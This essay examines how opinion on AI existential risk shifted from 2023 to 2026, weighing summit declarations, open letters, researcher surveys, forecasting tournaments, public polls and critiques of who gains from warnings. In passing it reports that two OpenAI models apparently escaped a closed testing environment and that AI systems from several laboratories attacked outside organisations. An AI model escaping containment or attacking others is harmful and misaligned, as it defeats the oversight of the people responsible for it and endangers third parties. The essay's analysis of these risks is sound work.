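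The Bletchley Declaration does not use the word "extinction" or suggest that machines might take over. The governments said they were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and a catastrophe in either could kill many people without ending humanity or human control of the future. In the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader noticed the omission and graded the wording "maybe B+", with higher marks for the number and importance of the countries.

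A government could accept every sentence of the declaration and still regard AI existential risk as far-fetched, so we can't assume that the twenty-eight governments that signed it believed in the risk. But they did treat loss of control as a subject for diplomacy. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk covered matters connected with existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy and civil rights. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government also commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio. He had previously left safety to others for years.

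### The cooling of 2024 and 2025

A follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024 continued most of this. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and twenty-seven countries and the EU a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and its hosts had other priorities. France used it to attract investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* records that sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the closing declaration. That is about twice as many as signed at Bletchley, but the Paris declaration was easier to sign. The official text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) opens with a paragraph on the public interest and "digital divides". A passage quoted by ThePrint lists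 safety alongside sustainable development, innovation and respect for international law.

Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China signed the declaration but the United States and Britain did not. The two refusals may not have been a joint retreat from 2023. A British spokesperson complained that the declaration was not clear enough about how the world should govern AI, so Britain may still have wanted what was promised at Bletchley.

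The American objection was different. JD Vance, the new vice-president, opened by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, took this to mean putting innovation above everything, especially regulation and international agreements. Vance told the other leaders that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening rift between the powers.

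These remarks concern what governments should do, and a person could make them while privately thinking the risk considerable. They do not argue that Hinton and Bengio were mistaken. In under two years, the United States had gone from taking extinction "extremely seriously" to mocking the worry, and the most obvious change in between was an election. Vance showed that an American politician could once again dismiss the subject in front of the world's leaders, and he evidently expected no harm to come of it.

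Some skeptics thought the believers were becoming less worried. Rohit Krishnan, who had always found the existential threat fanciful, wrote in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* that he sensed "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers". He attributed it partly to disappointment with GPT-5, which he thought was amazing, and partly to the absence of any disaster. Several governments had treated a certain amount of computing power as a warning line. Companies had since trained models beyond it, including some that anyone could download, and no major attack on the Pentagon had followed.

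This is a fair point against those lines, but a much weaker one against people who expected disaster from machines more capable than any that existed in 2025. Krishnan also didn't name any believers who had changed their minds, so what he saw as people waking up may mostly have been a change in what he was reading.

At least some of the public remained worried. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter, though it asked for far more than a six-month pause. As with the earlier letter, the total reflects how many people an organised campaign could reach and is weak evidence of expert opinion.

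### 2026

The next large appeal came from employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. More than 1,100 of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic were among the signatories. The CAIS statement had named a priority without proposing a remedy, whereas these employees asked for the means to slow down their own work.

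In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 100 million views within days. Others had posted warnings when they left before him. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first two days.

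Lichtenberg thinks Coxon said much the same as his predecessors, but that his audience had changed. Surveys in February and March 2026 found that most Americans had turned against new data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of that year. By September, 77% of respondents in one poll were worried about paying more for electricity. People who are already angry with an industry are more willing to hear that it might kill them, and there was little such public anger when Hinton left Google.

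This explanation is plausible, but Lichtenberg probably overstates how similar the messages were. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which a reader could take for an office dispute, while Coxon told readers that their own lives were at stake. Neither the anger nor the wording shows that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg himself points out that a post can spread because it has already spread, whether or not it is true. And 100 million views doesn't mean that 100 million people saw the post, let alone agreed with it.

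The response from Coxon's colleagues is more informative than the number of views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The 2023 statement was one cautious sentence that committed its signatories to no figure, but three years later a senior employee could publish such a figure about his own company's product.

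Politicians from both parties responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was working on legislation to pause AI development, which he had apparently begun before Coxon's post appeared. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Alarm does not commit a senator to vote for any measure. But Cruz and Sanders agree about very little, and the Senate had seldom discussed human extinction before then.

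The same month, Dario Amodei, whose company Coxon had just left, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. President Trump rejected the idea, and at the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

By November, the people most worried about AI had become more worried. Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or bring down the government. Most people in AI safety still expected such dangers to be a few years off. The magazine also found that some observers who had been more skeptical now partly shared the concern.

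Part of the reason was a 5 November report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, four of its researchers concluded that AI was developing there roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because the company's own models were helping with the work. Believers have long feared that AI would speed up its own improvement until nobody could control it. However, Anthropic had blacked out the most important evidence, so outsiders could not check the figure. OpenAI then published richer data and found only a small increase in speed on a similar measure. Someone who was skeptical in October about a runaway acceleration could reasonably still be skeptical after reading both.

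### Researchers, laboratory heads and governments

The change of 2023 lasted among researchers. Neither Hinton nor Bengio went back to his earlier opinion, and people inside the laboratories now say in public what many once kept to themselves. One would expect this if the CAIS statement worked as its organisers hoped, because common knowledge is hard to undo. AI researchers still knew who had signed after Vance told the world that safety was last year's subject. None of this shows how many researchers agree with the signatories.

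Signing was a smaller change for the heads of the laboratories, some of whom had been giving warnings for years. Their companies kept building more powerful systems before and after they signed, and for three years their public concern did not interfere with their business plans. Amodei's essay was a departure because Anthropic would have to give something up if the slowdown happened. But a single essay is limited evidence, and Anthropic has called for everyone to slow down without yet doing so itself.

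Governments' positions changed the most. In 2025 Britain still wanted a more substantive agreement, but the United States no longer did. The American position had changed with the administration, without any visible reassessment of the danger. By the autumn of 2026, some senators in both parties called the risk frightening or wanted a pause, while the president had promised not to get in the industry's way.

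## Is dismissing the risk now a minority view?

Whether dismissing AI existential risk is a minority view depends on the group. Most AI researchers who answer surveys don't put the risk close to zero, and neither do most members of the public in the countries where pollsters have recently asked. But in a large 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave AI less than a one in 200 chance of wiping out humanity by 2100.

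### AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

The longest record of researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has four times surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so even the newest figures predate the alarms of 2026.

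In 2016, researchers estimated the probability that the long-run effect of human-level machines would be "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". From 2022, AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is almost exactly what AI existential risk means. The table gives the median answer to the first question for 2016 and to the second for later years. The last column gives the share of researchers who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

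| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 72% |

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the 2016 results. The fullest press account of the 2024 survey is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

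The median doubled in 2024, but that could happen even if few researchers changed their minds. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, and people prefer round numbers for estimates like this. Suppose 48 out of 100 researchers say 10% or more, and many of the others say 5%. The median is then 5%. If three of those who said 5% switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although the other 97 haven't changed their answers.

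Researchers' average estimate of the extinction risk seems to have changed little between 2023 and 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for 2023, and Portfolio reports 18.3% for 2024. The share of worried researchers also changed little. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024, across three versions of the extinction question, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave a chance of at least 25%.

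The share of these researchers who thought society should do more safety research rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and 2022 and by only three points afterwards, so most of the increase came before Hinton left Google.

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts did change their minds about dates. The surveys asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Unlike Bengio, most of the researchers seem to have revised their estimate of the danger much less than their dates.

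The comparison between years is rough because the 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors from two conferences, the later ones went to authors from six publication venues, and the response rate fell each time. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. These researchers have issued many of the recent warnings.

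### How many researchers are near zero?

A median doesn't show how common dismissal is. In 2022, 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly 0%. In 2023, about 58% put it at 5% or more, which leaves about 42% below 5%. In 2024, 49% answered the extinction question with a figure below 10%, but that group includes people who wrote 0% and others who wrote 9%, so 49% is only an upper limit on dismissal.

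Dismissal was therefore a large minority view, held by between a quarter and two-fifths of the researchers who answered in 2022 and 2023, depending on what counts as close to zero. Many of the others were optimists. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

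The researchers who answered may have been the ones who cared about the subject, and this kind of self-selection can affect results a lot. Before a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who attends such events, though the question also differed and AI had progressed for two more years.

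AI Impacts instead invites everyone on a list of authors, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This comparison can use only what is known about the people who did not answer, such as where they work, so it can't show whether a worried professor was more likely to reply than an unworried one with the same job.

If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest, their true share in 2024 would be 34% rather than 51%. Nobody can rule out a bias that large when nine in ten of those invited do not reply. But for half of all researchers to have put the risk at zero in 2022, those who put it above zero would have had to be three times as likely to answer as those who put it at zero. So the claim that half of researchers see at least a 10% chance is much more fragile than the claim that most do not put the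 chance at zero.

### Asking what worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reported a figure that skeptics much prefer. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and they analysed 4,260 replies. Their 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the analysed replies came from about 4% of those invited. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and people answered in their own words.

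Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with about 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. One respondent concerned about bad actors and armed forces was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". Another complained that people treat AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

This 3% and AI Impacts' 51% can both be right, because a researcher can worry most about something else and still think extinction likely enough to take precautions against. The 3% shows that few AI researchers worry about extinction above all else. It doesn't show how many consider extinction unlikely, because the question wasn't about likelihood. The category is also narrow, since O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, and some of those respondents may have had a permanent loss of control in mind.

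O'Donovan and colleagues also object to AI Impacts' method. They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They add that an organisation focused on existential risk chose the question. AI Impacts defends its approach in its *FAQ*, partly by arguing that four different wordings of the question about extreme risk gave similar answers.

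That reply answers the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result, but all four wordings asked for a probability. Wording has mattered a great deal on other subjects. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median date was 2042 for the automation of every task but 2098 for the automation of every *occupation*. Portfolio reports that Grace's team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If a change in wording can move a forecast by half a century, it would be unwise to make much of the difference between 5% and 10%.

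Press coverage has sometimes blurred the difference between extinction and other harms. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines about the 2023 survey were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and 5% was the median of widely varying answers rather than a consensus. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years, meaning more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A single very bad cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone, so the figure has little bearing on extinction.

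### Newer surveys of researchers

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The result matches Cybernews's online survey, run from 1 to 9 October, of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Almost 40% wanted to slow development, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and a quarter preferred the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

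In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers had been evenly divided. Asked what global pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Caution may have gained ground in the less than two years between the surveys, since the Cybernews survey took place a month after Coxon's resignation. But even a perfectly random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, enough to put the true share below half.

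The Cybernews respondents also did not give higher odds of disaster than researchers had in 2024. Slightly more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites the 51% from AI Impacts to show that academics without ties to the companies are worried too, and guesses that "current numbers would probably be higher". The Cybernews figure does not support that guess, although the sample is too small and the question too different to refute it.

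Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 7.8% of respondents to the Cybernews survey found it not at all plausible that an AI that could improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 30.4% found it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. This is a weak test of dismissal because the question assumes that a self-improving AI exists, and a skeptic may well think that won't happen. A "major risk" also need not mean extinction.

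The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts more directly about the risk that advanced AI will cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

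We can't tell how common each opinion is from fifty people picked by a newspaper, but their responses do show that some experts refuse to give a number. A table of medians doesn't show these refusals. A researcher who leaves AI Impacts' question blank because she thinks any answer would be made up counts towards neither the 51% nor the 49%, and she has not dismissed the risk.

### Have the respondents studied the question?

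Published AI researchers may know very little about the arguments for AI existential risk. In a 2025 study, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts whether they had heard of several ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

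Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) takes his figures to mean that most researchers are not worried because they "haven’t studied the question". That may be true of some of them, and it fits Krueger's memory of colleagues who dismissed arguments they did not know. But their lack of worry may instead explain why they haven't studied it, since people who fear a danger read far more about it than people who find it far-fetched. A researcher may also have thought about whether a machine would resist being switched off without knowing the technical term.

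The same objection applies to the worried respondents. If four-fifths of experts have never heard of instrumental convergence, then many of those who put the risk at 10% or more presumably haven't either. Believers can't discount the researchers at 0% for not having studied the arguments and still count everyone at 10% as an informed supporter.

Field's 78% helps answer the narrower question of how many researchers reject the whole subject. At most 22% of his respondents did not agree that researchers should be concerned. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 28% did not want safety research prioritized more, and two years earlier a quarter had put the risk at zero. The respondents and questions differed, and both "catastrophic risks" and "safety" cover far more than extinction. But none of the three results suggests that researchers who see nothing to worry about are close to a majority.

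### Forecasters

Superforecasters are the best-known group whose members typically give the risk a very low estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts on various threats for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, initially within their own group and later with the other, and could revise their figures. The institute offered prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasons.

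| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters, median | AI experts, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

At least half of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about one in 260 or less. Whether that counts as dismissing the risk depends on where one draws the line, but a superforecaster who said 10% would have been in the minority. The tournament's definition of extinction explains some of the difference from the AI Impacts figures. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, so a future in which billions of people lived under the permanent control of machines would not have qualified.

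Months of argument did little to bring the experts and the superforecasters closer to agreement. The experts were also not a neutral sample of their professions. They were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI existential risk as one of its main causes.

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but the institute has checked the shorter-term ones. Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

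This is embarrassing for the superforecasters, because expecting AI to advance slowly is one natural reason to estimate the danger as low. But it doesn't show that their estimate was wrong, since someone could badly underestimate how fast AI would improve at mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of it. The institute also found no clear difference in views on extinction between participants who did well on the short-term questions and those who did badly. Across all the subjects it could score, not just AI, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

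### The public

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said it was somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control.

A year later, Politico had the pollster Public First ask a similar question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Public First surveyed over 2,000 people in each country from 13 to 15 September 2026, with a stated margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity or saw a substantial or moderate risk that it would. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. In the United States, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, 17% thought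 it almost certain, 20% saw a substantial risk and 26% saw a moderate one.

Dismissal is thus a minority view among the public in all six countries. The totals exaggerate how alarmed people are, though, because "moderate" was the most popular of the three worried answers in the American poll, and nobody knows what probability respondents meant by it. The pollsters also asked in the week after Coxon's resignation, when the danger was getting heavy news coverage. People were already worried in the 2025 poll, but the questions differed, so the rise from 53% to 63% doesn't measure how much the worry grew.

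People may also mean less by these answers than the words suggest. In the 2025 poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, though someone can like a tool and still fear where the technology is heading. But if the 17% of Americans who chose "almost certain" in 2026 really expected AI to destroy humanity, many of them would likely be doing something drastic about it. Some probably picked the answer that best expressed their dislike of AI.

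The public is less united about what to do. In Politico's poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. Trump's 2024 voters were almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% against. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults later that month, which asked about slowing down instead of pausing. In that poll, 55% called slowing down a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and nearly a third were unsure or gave no answer.

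## How much evidence do the endorsements provide?

An endorsement is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation to 90% of the patients who need one and to 30% of those who don't. His recommendation triples the odds that a patient needs it. If he recommended it to everybody, his recommendation would provide no evidence, however eminent he was. Hinton and Bengio have no comparable record, because nobody can repeatedly check whether a person is right about human extinction. People therefore have to judge indirectly how much evidence these warnings provide.

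### What a signature asserts

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the CAIS statement. Two days after it came out, he wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." The headlines had surprised him. He had thought the statement grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious but no reason to panic. He concluded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

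Anyone who knew Bruce Schneier's work could have guessed that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction, even though he signed the statement. In a 2018 book he had called fear of AI "a mirror of our own society". He worried more about catastrophes involving AI in control of physical machinery, where an attacker who finds one flaw can break into every machine of the same type. We can't tell from his misreading how many other signatories misread the 22-word statement, though few people would announce such a mistake in public.

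In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which Schneier quoted with approval, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a significant scientific advance. They argued that if the heads of the laboratories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Researchers who believed this, they argued, should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination.

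Signatories continued to develop AI after signing, which is good evidence that few signatories expected extinction within a year or two. It doesn't show that they thought extinction unlikely, since people may see no need to shut down the systems of 2023 if the ones they fear are a decade away. A laboratory head may also believe, conveniently but sincerely, that if he stops, a less careful rival will build those systems first.

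Romero (2023), in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, thought people had misread Hinton in a different way. They noticed how afraid he was and how many experts agreed with him, but overlooked how uncertain he was. "He's not worried because he knows, but because he doesn't know," Romero wrote. Similarly, an engineer who can't tell whether a damaged bridge will hold gives drivers a strong reason to stay off it without predicting that it will fall. If Romero is right, Hinton's testimony is strong evidence against being sure that AI is safe, but much weaker evidence about whether the risk is 2% or 50%.

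Some believers have gone further than the statement by estimating the probability of extinction. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts it at about 80%, Alexander reports. The estimates are too far apart for both men to be good judges of the risk, but a reader can learn far more about what each man believes from his estimate than from a signature.

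### Whether the builders of AI can foresee its dangers

Philip Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that journalists have mostly assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines that assumption for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The essayist thinks that a friend who had doubted the danger changed his mind too much after hearing Hinton in May 2023.

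The three men have each worked in the field for 30 to 40 years. That makes them as credible as other deep learning experts, but they know less about the details of current models than the people who build them. They stand out because they backed neural networks when most researchers expected AI to come from programming machines with explicit symbols and rules, and they kept working on them through an unproductive period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s.

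The essayist partly discounts this success. Hinton chose neural networks because they resembled the brain, but they probably work because they can represent data in a very large number of dimensions. A reader suggested that the brain may work for the same reason, in which case imitating it was a sound approach. The pioneers also failed, like nearly everyone else, to foresee how fast AI would improve in the years just before 2023, which is harder to excuse. The essayist concludes that the subject has "no real experts" comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do, but would still give the pioneers more weight than most other sources, and any single expert less weight than on most other questions.

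We also can't use the bet to decide which of the pioneers to believe, because LeCun made it too, with the same success, and he thinks the other two are wrong about extinction.

Part of Hinton's warning, however, is closely related to his own work. Replying to a reader, the essayist recalls an interview in which Hinton said he became concerned while designing a learning method closer to the brain's. He said he realised that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, was going to be better than any brain-inspired method. Few people are better placed to judge that. But to get from that claim to extinction, one must also assume that people will fail to control machines that learn better than they do, and that the rest of society will fail to contain the damage.

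The economist Tyler Cowen thinks AI researchers have no special competence to judge how society would cope with AI. In *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, Cowen (2023) compares them with public-health officials during the pandemic, who were trained to put safety first and, he thinks, helped keep American schools closed far too long. He has seen no proper cost-benefit analysis from those who want to pause AI, which might cure cancer or help deflect an asteroid. He adds that predicting how multiple AI systems would check and balance one another, as human institutions do, would require social science as well as computer science, and he can't say who is capable of it.

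Cowen's best example is Albert Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to build nuclear weapons and said in 1954 that the world would be better off without them. Most Americans have so far disagreed with his later view, and being a great physicist gave him no special authority on whether the bomb was worth having. But it did qualify him to judge whether physicists could build one, and he was right that they could. Hinton's claim that machines may soon outthink people is also a technical judgment within his own field.

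Cowen also observes that national security specialists, who deal with serious risks all the time, had not resigned in large numbers to warn about AI. This argument is weaker, because people used to draw the same conclusion from the silence of AI researchers, and Krueger found that his silent colleagues often did not know the arguments.

Cowen thinks the debate is largely about what people already believed. He already believed that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that intelligence is not the dominant factor in human affairs, and that intellectuals easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He admits that nobody can quite say who is an expert in choosing between these assumptions and those of people who take the extinction risk seriously. His argument is therefore a reason to give Hinton's judgment less weight, but it doesn't support giving Cowen's more.

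### Who gains from a warning

Several of the people who warn about AI also sell it. Critics called the CAIS statement hype as soon as it came out, and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested as much in its headline. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings help sell AI even if the danger is real and Amodei believes every word he writes. AI companies have spent enormous sums, which they will recover only if people use AI throughout their lives. They therefore need the public to think AI is extraordinarily powerful, and warning that it could end humanity makes it sound that way. If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

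Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the state to write rules that favour its established firms. If every developer had to pay a hypothetical $10 million a year for safety audits, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while one with $20 million would lose half its revenue. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, points out that laboratories can slow down without anyone's permission. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that he takes their appeals to the government as requests for protection from competitors. Amodei replies that without an exemption from competition law, a joint slowdown might count as collusion. That answers Sacks only in part, because competition law doesn't stop Anthropic from slowing down alone.

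The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) found behaviour that fits the suspicion. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's agency for testing AI, said the companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought they were building "a wall or a moat" against smaller rivals and using safety as the reason. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction had again drawn attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI that helps kill people. Even Kokotajlo, who fears extinction far more than most, said the companies' talk served to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

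Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another theory, that the companies want to slow down because they are spending too much on a race none of them can win. So people have attributed the same warnings both to a wish to attract capital and to a wish to stop spending it. Either explanation could be right, but finding a selfish motive proves little, because people can find one for almost anything a company does.

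Alexander thinks the stories about hype, distraction and capture are all clearly false. Surveys show that academics with no company to promote are worried too, and some of the loudest warnings come from people who gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also argues that the laboratory heads were worried before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger from superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist and he had no job in the technology industry. By 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI and telling an interviewer that he feared an "arms race" between companies.

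Alexander overstates his first point when he says that outside experts are "just as concerned" as those at the companies. The survey he cites covers mostly academics, so it shows that outsiders are concerned but not how their concern compares with that of insiders. He also describes Hinton as unaffiliated, which became true only when Hinton left Google.

The record from 2013 refutes the claim that Amodei invented his fear to sell a product. It doesn't refute Serazio, since a sincere warning can still attract investors, or explain why the companies prefer auditors of their own choosing. But if Amodei already feared superintelligence in 2013, his fear didn't come from anything he later saw inside a laboratory, and it may be part of why he entered the industry. His 2023 signature therefore gives believers weaker evidence than one from a person who had changed his mind, although it counts for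 something that ten years of close contact with AI did not reassure him. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures are stronger evidence because they did change their minds, and gave up an opinion that was convenient for them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt that the warnings are marketing. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, he discusses interviews in which AI workers gave their personal views on extinction. He says most were former employees because the companies discourage current staff from talking about it. That policy would be strange if such talk sold products, though less so if the companies wanted to choose who spoke.

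Anthropic also told investors about "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its planned share sale, according to Mint's *AI race*. Companies list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage isn't marketing, but it is only weak evidence of what Anthropic believes.

Hindustan Times argues that the warnings intensified in 2026 because the danger had increased. Systems from several laboratories had attacked outside organisations, and Britain's AI Security Institute had accidentally launched an attack while testing a model. But the companies were preparing their share sales in the same period, so the timing is also consistent with a commercial motive.

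Skeptics have employers and investors too. LeCun worked for Meta during the 2023 debate and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that he has called "capture and centralized control" of AI the biggest danger. Rules that favoured larger rivals would presumably hurt his business. Jensen Huang, who told Trump in front of a conference audience that there had been too much alarmism, heads Nvidia, which sells AI chips. But an employer's interests don't always predict what people say. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, Common Dreams reported.

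If we exclude everyone with a stake in the issue, we are left with academics, who disagree, and people who gave up jobs or shares in order to speak. Giving these up is good evidence that they are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. People have also given up everything they owned because they believed prophets who wrongly predicted the date of the world's end.

### Whether the endorsements are independent

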